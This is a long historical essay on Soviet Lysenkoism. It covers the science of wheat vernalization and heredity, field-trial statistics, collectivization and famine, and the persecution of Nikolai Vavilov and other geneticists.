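# State-enforced pseudoscience in Soviet and Maoist agriculture

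## Soviet farming, plant heredity and two ways a plan can fail

From the 1930s to the 1960s, the Soviet government made its farms follow false doctrines about plants, and it dismissed, jailed or shot many of the scientists who objected. The People's Republic of China adopted several of these doctrines in the 1950s and promoted them most forcefully from 1958 to 1960, as the country entered the deadliest famine of the twentieth century. Historians call the Soviet part Lysenkoism, a term for both the doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and the political campaign that enforced them.

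Lysenko was a Ukrainian peasant's son who rose from a junior post at a breeding station to lead Soviet farm science. Nikolai Vavilov, the plant geneticist who had built up much of that science, died in prison in 1943. Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union until his death in 1953, backed Lysenko. So did Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin until 1964. Mao Zedong led Communist China from its founding in 1949 until his death in 1976.

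### Winter wheat and spring wheat

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn. It sprouts, spends the winter as a low green tuft and flowers late the next spring. They sow spring wheat in spring, and it ripens the same summer. The two differ biologically as well as in when they are sown. A typical winter variety sown in a warm May mostly keeps making leaves, because it needs a period of cold before it will flower readily. *Contemplation on wheat vernalization* (Milec, Strejčková and Šafář, 2023) gives this period as three to eight weeks at low temperatures above freezing. The need for cold protects the plant by delaying its flower buds until the worst frosts are over. A grower can also supply the cold artificially by chilling moistened seed before sowing it in spring, a treatment called vernalization.

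Winter wheat usually yields more than spring wheat. In present-day Russia it averages 3.82 tonnes per hectare against 1.96 for spring wheat, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Russia Wheat* (2025), which attributes the gap mostly to winter wheat's longer growing season. Geography must also explain some of the gap, since winter wheat grows mainly in the European part of the country and spring wheat in the Volga region, the Urals and Siberia.

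Winter wheat yields more than spring wheat, but the crop may die before spring. Agronomists call this loss winterkill and measure it as the area sown in autumn minus the area still alive after winter. Frost can kill the plants, and so can snow that thaws and refreezes as a crust, which smothers them if it lies for a few weeks, according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *Russia's 2021 Ice Crusting Event Caused Production Drop for Winter Wheat* (2022). Russian winterkill has mostly stayed below 4 percent in recent years, but in the 2003/04 season ice crusts destroyed about 30 percent of the wheat area. Much of winter wheat's extra yield comes from its extra months in the ground, so a planner who understandably wants that yield without the winter risk would lose much of it by sowing in spring.

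### What a plant passes on

Whether a wheat plant needs cold depends on its genes. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how a plant grows. The plant inherits it from its parents and passes it on through its pollen and egg cells. Most genes have several variants, called alleles. Biologists in 1930 did not yet know that genes are made of DNA. They did know from crossing experiments that genes behave as separate units, and from work on fruit flies that genes sit on chromosomes, the threads inside the cell nucleus.

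The most important gene here is *VRN1*, which bread wheat carries on three related pairs of chromosomes. Winter varieties have the intact form on all three pairs. Spring varieties have an altered form on at least one, typically with a piece of DNA inserted or missing near the start of the gene, which lets the gene switch on with little or no cold. The altered form is dominant, meaning that one copy is enough to have this effect.

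Cold affects *VRN1* differently. According to Milec and colleagues, weeks of chilling change chemical marks on the proteins that package the gene, the gene becomes active, and the plant can flower. The DNA sequence does not change. The offspring of a chilled winter wheat are still winter wheat and need chilling themselves, probably because the marks are erased while the seed develops.

The same holds for most of what happens to a plant during its life. Wheat on well-manured soil grows tall and heavy, but its seed carries the same alleles as the seed of a stunted sister plant in the next field. Biologists have discarded the older idea, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that organisms pass on what they acquire in life. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to a study of tame and aggressive foxes, gives the accepted view that selection acts on variation already present and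 that traits pass down as alleles. Plants occasionally pass a chemical mark to their offspring, but these exceptions do not support the idea that a grower can train one kind of wheat into another.

Impure seed can make such training seem to work. Suppose a sack of spring wheat contains a few grains of a winter type, and someone sows it in autumn. Frost kills nearly everything. The survivors and their offspring are winter wheat, and a hopeful observer concludes that the cold has converted the variety. In fact, the cold killed the spring wheat and left the winter wheat that was already in the sack, without changing any plant's heredity.

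### Breeding a variety and testing it

Plant breeders do this picking on purpose. A breeder who wants a wheat that is both hardy and productive crosses a hardy parent with a productive one. The first generation is uniform. In the second, the parents' alleles recombine and the plants differ widely, so the breeder keeps the best, sows their seed in separate rows and chooses again. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, and each round of self-pollination halves the share of genes at which a plant carries two different alleles. Of the genes that differed between the parents, half are still mixed after one round and about 3 percent after five. The line needs those five rounds before it breeds more or less true, which takes five years at one generation a year, and yield trials add more time.

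*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that Soviet geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko said he could produce them in two to three. Even the geneticists' schedule was fast, and they would have needed greenhouses or southern stations to grow more than one generation a year.

A field trial has to separate the effect of a new variety or treatment from everything else that affects a harvest. It needs control plots of the old variety, or of untreated seed, in the same field and season, with the same sowing date and manure. Without them, the experimenter can mistake the effect of a good summer for the effect of the method. The trial also needs repetition, because soil, drainage and weeds vary over a few metres, and two plots sown with identical seed never yield the same. The experimenter also has to assign the plots at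 random, or the favoured seed tends to end up on the better ground.

Researchers can then use statistics to calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce. In an invented but realistic example, the yields of identical plots vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The difference between one treated plot and one control then has a standard deviation of about 14 percent (10 times the square root of 2), so a useless treatment will beat the control by 10 percent or more in roughly one trial out of four. With 32 plots of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 2.5 percent, and a useless treatment will practically never show a 10 percent gain. A real gain of 5 percent, which would be valuable across a national crop, begins to be distinguishable from chance.

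If a hundred farms each try the useless treatment on a single plot, about 24 will see a gain of 10 percent or more, and about as many will see a loss that large. If only the farms with those gains report their results, the minister will see about two dozen successes and no failures, and no later calculation can correct the bias. A sound trial therefore counts every plot. It also runs over several years and places, because a treatment that helps in a dry spring may do harm in a wet one.

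The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out much of this method at Rothamsted, an English research station, during the 1920s. Soviet agronomists also had statisticians. One of them, Nikolai Derevitskii, headed the station in Azerbaijan where the young Lysenko worked, so it is all the more surprising that Lysenko later rejected statistics altogether.

### Soviet genetics in the 1920s

Few countries were better placed to do such work. Vavilov travelled to about fifty countries to gather seeds of crops and their wild relatives, and built a collection for breeders to use. In the mid-1920s his staff grew 185 varieties year after year under a single programme, at sites from Murmansk in the Arctic to Turkmenistan. By 1927 there were 115 sites. When the English geneticist William Bateson, Vavilov's former teacher, visited in 1925, he found 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers. Harper (2017),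 in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, attributes this scale to massive state funding and the backing of Lenin, the founder of the Soviet state.

The American geneticists Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller came to work in the Soviet Union, and Soviet researchers went to the United States and Germany. More than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. The same year, Vavilov became president of the new Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL), the top Soviet body for farm research. Agronomy outside genetics was strong too. The historian Stephan Merl writes in *Why did the attempt under Stalin to increase agricultural productivity...* that by the end of the 1920s Russian experts had a leading role in international farm research and knew their own regions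 in detail.

So the state had people who could tell a good method from a bad one. But they were vulnerable because their money came only from the government, which expected results in the fields. Bateson partly noticed this weakness. He thought the government was sincere about science, and he also remarked that it regarded science as "the best of all propaganda".

### Collective farms and grain deliveries

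In the late 1920s most Soviet grain still came from small peasant farms, many of them divided into scattered strips. Yields were low by European standards but rising. The economic plan the government adopted in April 1929 assumed that small farms would predominate for a long time. Late that year Stalin dropped the assumption and began forced collectivization, in which officials made peasants surrender their land, animals and tools and work on large collective farms. By the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to one.

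Collectivization served procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain, which fed the cities and paid for industry through exports. It did so because, as the economist Natalya Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine*, one collective granary is easier to search than a hundred separate households. Collectivization also left peasants with little reason to grow more than they needed, since the state could take the whole surplus. By Merl's figures, under the system established during the 1930s, the state paid only about a fifth of what grain cost to produce. Horses died or disappeared, and tractors did not make up for them until the 1950s. Weeds spread, and grain yields per hectare averaged some 15 percent below those of the small farms the collectives had replaced.

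Famine followed in 1932–33. Estimates of the death toll range from 5 to 10.8 million, according to Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*. Ukraine suffered worst, although they calculate that its 1932 harvest, while poor, would have fed its people if the state had not taken nearly half of it. They also find that the state took more from provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians, even where harvests were similar.

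Meanwhile, the government was making its own harvest data less reliable. It published exaggerated figures as proof that its policies worked and gave a franker report only to the highest officials. In 1933 it stopped counting grain in the barn and began counting what stood ripe in the field before harvest, which ignored losses of 20 to 30 percent. Criticizing policy was also dangerous. Moisei Vol'f, who had helped design the farming part of the 1929 plan, publicly questioned hasty collectivization. The police arrested him early in 1933, and the state executed him soon after.

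Local officials had to answer for the current year's deliveries, so they planned for the short term. This discouraged crop rotation. Resting part of the land from grain, or putting it under grass, raises the total harvest over several years, but it immediately reduces the area under grain, and the state calculated each farm's deliveries by area. Officials therefore treated sensible rotation as a crime against the state. From the late 1920s the leadership also pressed scientists for quick results, which put a breeder who asked for five years at a disadvantage to an agronomist who offered bigger harvests from the next sowing.

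### Target failure and model failure

Any plan to raise a harvest combines a goal with beliefs about how to reach it, and either can cause harm. The planner's beliefs about how actions lead to results, such as how sowing density affects yield, are called a world model.

A plan can fail in two ways. Target failure is harm that follows because the goal pursued omits something that matters, even when the facts are known. For example, a man driving to catch a flight cares only about the time, so he races past a school as the children come out, knowing that he might hit one. Model failure is harm that follows because the world model is false, whatever the goal. A careful driver with an old map might take a road that crosses a river by a bridge, not knowing that a flood has carried the bridge away. Correcting one kind of failure does not correct the other, since a better map would not make the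 first driver slow down and more concern for others would not make the second driver's map accurate.

A sign, or a passenger who had heard about the flood, might still have saved the second driver. A driver who throws out every passenger who mentions the bridge will trust his map for much longer. Error correction is the general name for the ways people find and drop false beliefs. In farming, it consists of trials, statistics, criticism and independent reports.

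This distinction helps sort the Soviet and Chinese campaigns. For each one, it matters what the leaders wanted, what they believed about plants and soil, and who was still free to tell them they were wrong.

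## Vernalization, 1929 to 1936

Vernalization was the first method that the Soviet state made farms adopt on Lysenko's word. It had a real basis, since chilled winter wheat does flower after a spring sowing. But Lysenko also claimed that the treatment greatly raised yields and permanently changed the plant's heredity. Both claims were false, and by 1935 Soviet agronomists had the field data to refute the one about yields.

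### Chilling seed by the tonne

Newspapers abroad printed instructions for vernalizing grain in the early 1930s. In *Treatment of Seed*, a New Zealand version from 1933 (Papers Past), a worker moistens the grain with a third of its weight in water and spreads it 9 to 10 inches deep on a floor at 55 to 60 degrees Fahrenheit (13 to 16 °C). When the first shoots break through the seed coat, the worker cools the grain so that the seedlings stay alive but hardly grow. *The Unknown Lysenko* (Zhivotovsky, 2014), a Russian defence of Lysenko, gives chilling times of one to two weeks at 5 to 10 °C for spring wheat and four to seven weeks at lower temperatures for winter wheat. The farm then sows the damp seed in spring.

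Vernalizing seed in a laboratory takes a tray and a refrigerator. A collective farm that sowed 500 hectares at 150 kilograms per hectare (round figures, for illustration) would have had to treat 75 tonnes of seed. Its workers would have had to carry 25 tonnes of water and spread the grain over about 400 square metres of floor, or more once it swelled. Wet, sprouting grain also gives off heat, so they had to keep turning it with shovels. Without refrigeration, the farm depended on the weather to keep the grain cold.

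Even Zhivotovsky, who admires the method, concedes that it failed on a mass scale. A small error in temperature or moisture overheated the seed, or let the shoots grow so long that they snapped in the seed drill. The right timing depended on both the variety and the district, so every region would have had to run its own experiments first, and the country did not have enough trained people for this.

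### What the cold does

In 1960 the French botanist Pierre Chouard defined vernalization as "the acquisition or acceleration of the ability to flower by a chilling treatment". Cold makes the plant ready to flower, but it does not raise yield by feeding the plant or giving it more leaves. Winter wheat sown in April also loses the extra months of growth that give it a high yield. Spring wheat needs little or no cold, so chilling can at best bring its harvest forward by some days.

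Ripening a few days earlier can matter where drought sets in before the grain has filled. The plant scientist R. O. Whyte, whom Zhivotovsky quotes, thought in 1948 that farmers were unlikely to use vernalization widely, except perhaps in parts of countries such as the Soviet Union or India where those few days mattered. Breeders still use it to make two varieties flower at the same time so they can cross them.

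Lysenko also held that wheat inherited vernalization, so chilled winter wheat would permanently become spring wheat. In fact, the offspring need chilling again. The encyclopedia article *Vernalization* cites the plant biologist Richard Amasino on this point, but it also mentions two authors who still defend Lysenko.

In 1953 the Hungarian Ministry of Agriculture ordered a young plant biologist, György Rédei, to confirm the inherited change. Somssich points out in *A Short History of Vernalization* that the order was to confirm the change, not to test it. Rédei could not confirm it and published that result. A Soviet journal then printed the paper in Russian. When Rédei had it translated back into Hungarian, he found that the journal's editor had altered his results to support Lysenko.

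Lysenko's experiments were too small to support his claims. According to *Stamping Out Science, 1948*, he would run an experiment with two plants and, when one died, leave it out of the results. The survivor might have been a stray spring plant from an impure sack of seed, or the offspring of a chance cross with one.

### A pea in Azerbaijan

Others had chilled seed long before Lysenko. In 1837–38 an American, Colonel Abbott, soaked winter wheat until it sprouted, kept the seedlings in the cold, sowed them in April and May, and got grain, just as he would have from spring wheat. Later in the nineteenth century, John Klippart studied the subject in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia.

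The German botanist Gustav Gassner studied cold treatment systematically. In 1910 he obtained the use of three large refrigerators in Hamburg, set at 1–2, 5–6 and 12 °C, and compared how different plants responded to each temperature, varying their age and the length of exposure. By Somssich's account, he found that chilling soaked seed could be enough. He published his results in 1918, before Lysenko's work, though Zhivotovsky credits Lysenko with discovering that the cold has to act on barely sprouted seed. Borinskaya and colleagues note that none of this earlier work had shown any gain in yield.

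Lysenko came to vernalization through peas. The breeding station at Ganja in Azerbaijan, where he arrived in 1925, wanted legumes that would grow through the mild winter and feed livestock in early spring. Among the peas he sowed before winter, a variety called Victoria ripened first, though it was not normally early. He reasoned that Victoria needed more cold than the others, which usually delayed it after a spring sowing, and that a winter in the ground had met this need and let it grow faster afterward. This was a clever inference, and he went on to sow cereals on many different dates to see whether they behaved in the same way.

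A visitor to Ganja found Lysenko "fearless and undoubtedly talented" as an experimenter, but uneducated and extremely egotistical, according to Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* (2005). When the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov criticized his handling of data, Lysenko answered that mathematics had no place in biology.

### From one field to a national order

Lysenko presented his work at the Leningrad congress of January 1929 and attracted little notice. His next step reached a larger audience because several harsh winters with little snow had recently killed much of the country's winter grain. He and his father chilled winter wheat seed and sowed it on the family's land in spring. The crop was ready for harvest by summer, and local and national newspapers reported it as something close to a miracle.

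The field proved that winter wheat could ripen after a spring sowing. But it could not show that the crop yielded more than ordinary spring wheat would have on the same land, which is what a farmer choosing between the two needed to know.

The newspapers may have been less important than they seem. The historian Lukas Joos argues in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (ed. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) that the press merely repeated the views of officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had their own motives for favouring Lysenko. Their minister, Aleksandr Shlikhter, promoted vernalization as a wonder technique. In the autumn of 1929 Lysenko took charge of a new laboratory in Odessa, created for his work.

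On 11 November 1929 the national farming newspaper published the opinions of four specialists: the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin, and Maksimov. They called vernalization promising and advised comprehensive tests before farms adopted it widely. In 1931, after two harvests at most, the government ordered immediate adoption anyway, and the area sown with vernalized seed grew rapidly.

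In Odessa, Lysenko found that chilling winter wheat in bulk was impractical. He turned to chilling spring wheat and claimed that this would make it ripen sooner and yield more. His fame still came from the winter wheat on his father's land, but he was now promising gains from spring wheat, on which chilling has much less effect.

Lysenko did not cause the famine of 1932–33, which followed soon after the order. In 1932 he ran a laboratory and had just acquired a journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*. Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, dates Lysenko's rise to prominence to the mid-1930s. Some farms may have lost part of their crop to badly treated seed, but in Ukraine, which suffered worst, procurement took the grain people needed. The famine did help Lysenko. After it, the commissar for agriculture, Iakov Iakovlev, told Vavilov to assist Lysenko's work fully, and Vavilov did so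 in good faith.

### Fifteen percent, by questionnaire

Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15 percent. According to the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), he based the figure solely on farmers' answers to questionnaires, without any controlled experiments.

Without an untreated plot alongside, a farm chairman could only compare the treated field with last year's crop or another field, or guess. He had probably put the treated seed on good land and sown it on time, because the authorities were taking an interest in it. If a batch of treated seed had rotted in the barn and the farm had sown ordinary seed instead, he might not have counted that field as vernalized.

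He also had good reason to fear reporting no gain. The state had ordered the treatment, so such a report amounted to admitting that the farm had botched the work, and officials might suspect sabotage. All these errors inflated the reported gains, so a thousand more questionnaires would have made the average steadier but left it too high.

The claims sometimes grew abroad. According to another New Zealand newspaper report from 1933, in Papers Past, a professor told gardeners in Wellington that the treatment had increased Ukrainian yields by 111 to 140 percent. The original figures may have been yields of 111 to 140 percent of the untreated crop, or gains of 11 to 40 percent. In Sydney the following year, J. G. Churchward told a meeting of agriculture graduates that the value of the system was still "entirely speculative" (*Chilled Wheat*, Papers Past).

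### Four kilograms per hectare

Petr Konstantinov, a leading plant breeder, checked Lysenko's claim about vernalization against yields from trials at many stations. He published the criticism with Lisitsyn and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, a popular magazine article, reports Konstantinov's 1935 result that vernalization had added about 4 kilograms of grain per hectare. Lysenko claimed twenty times as much.

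Soviet wheat commonly yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, according to figures cited by Borinskaya and colleagues. If yields in the trials were similar, Konstantinov's gain of 4 kilograms was about half a percent, and Lysenko's gain of 80 was about 11 percent, not far below his figure from the questionnaires. Assuming again that the yields of identical plots vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent, a trial would need about seven plots of each kind to begin to distinguish a gain of 80 kilograms from chance, and about 2,800 to do the same for a gain of 4. Konstantinov's figure is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but he could hardly have missed a gain as large as Lysenko claimed.

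Besides the labour vernalization required, Huxley lists among its drawbacks a greater risk of covered smut, a fungal disease of the grain, and a doubled sowing rate to make up for damaged kernels. Doubling a rate of 150 kilograms per hectare takes another 150 kilograms of good grain, so a farm that did this would have lost grain even if it had gained the 80 kilograms Lysenko claimed. Not every farm can have doubled its seed, but a much smaller increase would also have cancelled a gain of 4 kilograms. Chilling sometimes harmed the seed, and by 1935 it was clear that the treatment took too much work and could lower germination.

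Konstantinov and the officials both wanted more grain but disagreed about what chilled seed would do in the field, so the campaign failed because the officials had a mistaken model of vernalization. Soviet scientists could have corrected the mistake, since Soviet stations had run the trials and the results had been published, but the press went on praising vernalization.

### The scientists who helped

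In *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, the Norwegian historian of science Nils Roll-Hansen argues that the political intervention in science had two conditions. Lysenko had first won wide acceptance among scientists, and a view of science common in the policy debates of the early 1930s made strong state intervention seem legitimate. Roll-Hansen writes of the "complicity of science in its own destruction", and he rejects the division between good scientists and a fraud with political friends. In the later book that Times Higher Education reviewed, he argues that Lysenko's early experiments fitted what plant physiologists then knew, and that the bad science developed from good science.

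In 1932 Vavilov told an international congress of geneticists at Ithaca, New York, that Lysenko's remarkable discovery opened enormous possibilities for plant breeders. In 1933 the British Imperial Bureau of Plant Genetics devoted a bulletin to Lysenko's work and gave *yarovizatsiya* the Latinized name "vernalization".

An earlier Russian case also suggests that the attitude of scientists mattered. Before the Revolution, Nikolai Demchinskii and his son Boris promoted a new way of growing cereals in beds as a cure for the country's food shortages. The historian Olga Elina, writing in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's collection, finds it similar to Lysenko's later method. She attributes the rejection of the Demchinskiis' method and the acceptance of Lysenko's mainly to the scientific community's role in promoting Lysenko's career. The comparison is imperfect because by 1931 the government was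 also far more willing to order farms across the country to adopt a new method.

Scientists endorsed a narrower use of vernalization than officials imposed. Vavilov wanted to cross plants in his collection that flowered at different times, and chilling the seed made them flower together. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe how agricultural officials turned this laboratory procedure into a way of raising yields in crops from wheat and beans to potatoes and cotton. Roll-Hansen is probably right about how Lysenko gained his scientific standing, and Vavilov's continued support protected that standing even after tests had failed to confirm the yields. But scientific approval cannot explain the 1931 order, which went against published scientific advice.

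Roll-Hansen emphasizes what Soviet writers called the practice criterion, the idea that practical success shows whether a theory is true. The criterion seems reasonable for a seed treatment, which can be tested in controlled field trials. Lysenko's supporters, however, treated mass use on collective farms as the decisive test. A farm chairman's answers to a questionnaire could therefore outweigh an experiment station's trial, and supporters could dismiss a physiologist who objected as merely a theorist.

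### How the career outlived the method

Vernalization had visibly failed by 1935. That year Lysenko became a member of VASKhNIL and of the Central Executive Committee, nominally the highest body of the state, and in 1936 he became director of the Odessa institute.

Lysenko kept making new promises to officials before anyone had finished checking the old ones. A proper trial of any one of his ideas needed several seasons. He began with winter wheat sown in spring and moved on to chilled spring wheat. When a government decree of 1931 demanded better crop varieties on a schedule that leading scientists called unrealistic, he offered to beat it. In 1933 he began experiments with planting potatoes in summer.

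In the early 1930s the philosopher Isaak Prezent joined Lysenko and helped him extend an idea about flowering into a doctrine of heredity and evolution. In 1935 Lysenko presented it as a development of the work of Ivan Michurin, a famous fruit breeder who died that year, and called it Michurinist biology. Michurin's nursery had produced more than 130 new varieties, largely by crossing distantly related plants, and Borinskaya and colleagues find nothing in common between his main ideas and Lysenko's. The name still helped Lysenko because it linked his doctrine to a national hero. Vernalization was now only one part of the doctrine, so a bad result for the treatment no longer seemed to settle whether it was right.

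When vernalization undeniably failed, Lysenko blamed enemies. This explanation appealed to Stalin because he had already begun his policies of terror. It also let Lysenko dismiss any evidence against the method. If seed rotted in the barn, he could blame a saboteur, and if a careful trial found no gain, he could call the scientist who ran it hostile. Stronger evidence against vernalization became more dangerous to present, and several of Lysenko's critics later died in prison or were executed.

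At a week-long session of VASKhNIL in December 1936, Konstantinov, Lisitsyn, Vavilov and others were still able to criticize Lysenko's theories and experimental techniques openly and in detail. Lysenko and his followers attacked genetics as foreign, fascist and useless to farmers. The academy afterwards set aside considerable funds to expand genetics research, but Lysenko kept his posts.

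## The removal of Vavilov and his colleagues, 1935 to 1943

In the mid-1930s, Soviet planners could still get an honest answer about whether a farming method worked, often from institutions that Vavilov had built. The largest was the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad, which he had directed since 1924. He also ran the Institute of Genetics in the Academy of Sciences, and he was president of VASKhNIL until 1935. By early 1943 he was dead, and specialists took a serious risk if they told a minister that one of Lysenko's methods had failed.

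### Seeds, stations and trials

By 1941 the plant institute held seed from more than 187,000 varieties. *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose* (Cohen and Loskutov, 2016) calls it the first major seed bank in the world. Breeders searched the collection for hardiness or disease resistance, but it could also be used to check claims. If someone claimed to have turned a winter wheat into a spring wheat, a sceptic could sow the original variety from the collection beside the supposedly converted one.

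The institute had no cold storage, so its staff had to keep sowing the samples and harvesting fresh seed. They continued in secret during the German siege of Leningrad, which lasted from September 1941 to January 1944 and killed more than a million people. Nine of the institute's scientists starved to death rather than eat the collection, which survived.

The breeding stations turned this seed into crops for farms. In October 1940 Vavilov's wife, Elena Barulina, told the chief prosecutor that the institute and its stations had produced more than 500 new varieties. Over 200 had gone to farms, and about 300 were still in official trials. Their son, the physicist Yuri Vavilov, published her letter in *Long Search* (2008), along with many police and court papers. She was pleading for her husband and may have rounded up her figures. Still, by her count more varieties were in trials than had reached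 farms, whereas the government had ordered farms to adopt vernalization after two harvests at most.

At a conference in Moscow in October 1939, Vavilov complained that the farm commissariat was making all the stations change their breeding methods to suit Lysenko, without any experimental data to justify it. His example was the Polar Station, which had stopped crossing wheat and barley and so could no longer test whether crossing them worked better than grafting. Its staff now grafted one variety onto another, expecting the graft to combine their heredity, and only the potato department still made ordinary crosses. Vavilov pointed to experiments in which the cells of grafted plants had kept their own heredity. An American journal printed the main speeches, by Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, as *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940).

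New varieties then went to the state variety-testing network, which compared them in different regions so that officials knew which to recommend to farms in each. By August 1937 the secret police had arrested the network's head, Artemov. In a statement, he confessed to sabotage by neglecting local varieties on Vavilov's authority. Another prisoner stated that Vavilov had put Artemov in charge to carry out his main sabotage there.

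Specialists could also tell the government that a method was not ready, as four had done with vernalization in 1929. The police arrested two of the four, Maksimov in 1933 and Tulaikov by 1937, and later used statements by both against Vavilov.

### From the presidency to prison

Vavilov's difficulties began before Lysenko had much power. Kolchinsky and Shalimov's *The "Sixth Continent" of N. I. Vavilov* uses Communist Party records to show that by 1932 he could no longer choose his staff freely and had lost much of his control over his institutions. His critics had already settled on their main charges: that his research was remote from practice, his theories were alien to Marxism and he was loyal to bourgeois science.

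In 1935 the government demoted Vavilov from president to vice-president of VASKhNIL. He also lost his seat on the Central Executive Committee in the year Lysenko gained one.

Vavilov had persuaded both the organizers and his own government to hold the next International Congress of Genetics in Moscow in August 1937. Harper recounts that the government first banned all talks on human genetics, then insisted that the Soviet delegation choose the programme and the speakers, and finally cancelled the congress. Soviet officials lost the chance to hear foreign geneticists judge Lysenko's ideas in public. In December 1936, reports reached America that the police had arrested Vavilov, more than three years before they did. The geneticist Charles Davenport asked the State Department to pass on a protest, but it declined because the matter affected no American citizens or interests.

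VASKhNIL held its open debate on Lysenko's theories that same month. Harper sees the debate as a way to identify the defenders of genetics so that the authorities could incriminate them. Later events fit this view only loosely. Under interrogation, Aleksandr Muralov, Vavilov's successor as president of VASKhNIL, named Konstantinov as a saboteur. Yet Konstantinov, whose field data had contradicted Lysenko's claims for vernalization, was still working at Moscow's main agricultural academy in 1948.

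In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting of VASKhNIL's governing board that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot Muralov and his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and Georgii Meister. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, it shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges between 1936 and 1938. It also closed the Moscow institute of medical genetics in 1937 and shot the director, Solomon Levit, the following year. Lysenko became president of VASKhNIL in 1938.

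He used the post to appoint a former graduate student, Shundenko, as Vavilov's deputy at the plant institute, over Vavilov's strong objections. Vavilov became more defiant. "We shall go to the pyre, we shall burn," he told a meeting at the institute in March 1939, and added that he would not give up his convictions because people in high posts wanted him to.

In June Lysenko's ally Prezent quoted the remark about the pyre in a complaint to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. The genetics congress was now due to meet in Edinburgh, and Prezent warned that Vavilov and his supporters might turn it into a political demonstration in defence of science. He wrote that Vavilov was doing everything he could to suggest that the country persecuted science. Lysenko signed a note on the complaint agreeing with it. On 16 July Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, asked Molotov for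 permission to arrest Vavilov.

Permission did not come that year, but the government kept Vavilov from travelling to Edinburgh in August for the congress that had elected him its president. The organizers left an empty chair for him on the platform.

Vavilov and Lysenko still argued face to face at the October conference. Vavilov asked that stations adopt only methods that had passed exact scientific tests. He said that American farmers had sown 15 million acres of hybrid maize in 1938, gaining two and a half million tons of grain, and that Canadian breeders had stopped an epidemic of wheat rust with a resistant variety. Lysenko replied that in January the government had ordered a cold-resistant rye for the open steppe within two to three years and a productive winter wheat for Siberia within three to five. No geneticist could honestly promise to meet such deadlines, but Lysenko said he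 would gladly take the geneticists' advice if they could give even a hint of how to do it in time.

The editors of the American journal published these speeches in the summer of 1940 to answer claims that the Soviet government suppressed scientific disputes. On 6 August, the secret police arrested Vavilov in western Ukraine, where he was on a plant-collecting expedition.

Before Vavilov's arrest, Lysenko had not fully prevailed even inside the institutes. *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940* (Saito 2013) finds that around April 1940 geneticists still had more influence at the institute than Lysenko's followers and resisted his efforts to establish a base there. Lysenko took over as the institute's director after the arrest.

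Over eleven months, the investigator Aleksei Khvat questioned Vavilov some 400 times, for about 1,700 hours in all. By his own account, Vavilov admitted only to following harmful orders from Iakovlev, the former farm commissar, whom the state had already shot. His trial on 9 July 1941 lasted a few minutes. The judges sentenced him to death for treason, sabotage and helping to lead a "Labouring Peasant Party" that had never existed.

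Vavilov then wrote to Beria from prison, offering to finish a practical handbook on breeding disease-resistant crops within six months. Guards moved him to a death row cell in Saratov in October 1941, as the German army approached Moscow, and by the following April he had scurvy. In 1942 the state commuted his death sentence to twenty years but did not feed him enough, and he starved to death in the prison hospital in January 1943. The secret police had already destroyed the papers they took from him, including his manuscript on controlling plant diseases with resistant varieties.

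Borinskaya and colleagues count at least 10 leading researchers at Vavilov's institute who were shot by the state or died in prison. Another 12 spent many years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest. Borinskaya and colleagues note that their list is far from complete.

### How much was Lysenko's doing

Lysenko denied any part in Vavilov's arrest. When military prosecutors reviewed the case in 1955, he refused to come in for questioning. He sent them a letter praising Vavilov as a major scientist and maintaining that his disagreements with him had nothing to do with the police or the courts. In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, told Khrushchev that the agency's files contained reports of scientists blaming Lysenko but no evidence that they were right.

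Yuri Vavilov considers Lysenko's denial false, and the strongest document supporting his view is the complaint of June 1939. He suspects that Semichastny wanted to please Khrushchev, who was still protecting Lysenko. But Prezent had addressed the complaint to Molotov, and it is now in the State Archive, not the secret police archive, so Semichastny's staff may simply never have seen it.

The police had been watching Vavilov since 1930, when Lysenko was a newcomer in Odessa. Most of the order for Vavilov's arrest consists of statements about nonexistent conspiracies, which interrogators took from prisoners between 1931 and 1937. Only a few passages mention Lysenko. In those years the state also shot many people whom Lysenko had no reason to denounce, and it could have built a case against Vavilov, a merchant's son with friends in foreign universities, without Lysenko's help.

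Yet the police already had most of those statements by the end of 1937 and left Vavilov free for nearly three more years, so something else must have moved them to act. About a month after the complaint, Beria asked Molotov for permission to arrest Vavilov, saying that he and his school were running a campaign to discredit Lysenko as a scientist. Beria may have chosen the argument he thought Molotov would accept, so this does not prove that the complaint caused the request. Vavilov was not arrested until August 1940, which also suggests that other things mattered. Yuri Vavilov and the historian Yakov Rokityansky think the leaders waited until the war made foreign protests unlikely.

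Lysenko probably did not decide Vavilov's fate, and he could not have had Vavilov arrested without Stalin's consent. But he signed an accusation of anti-Soviet conduct less than two years after the state had shot his predecessors at VASKhNIL, so he must have known what the accusation could lead to.

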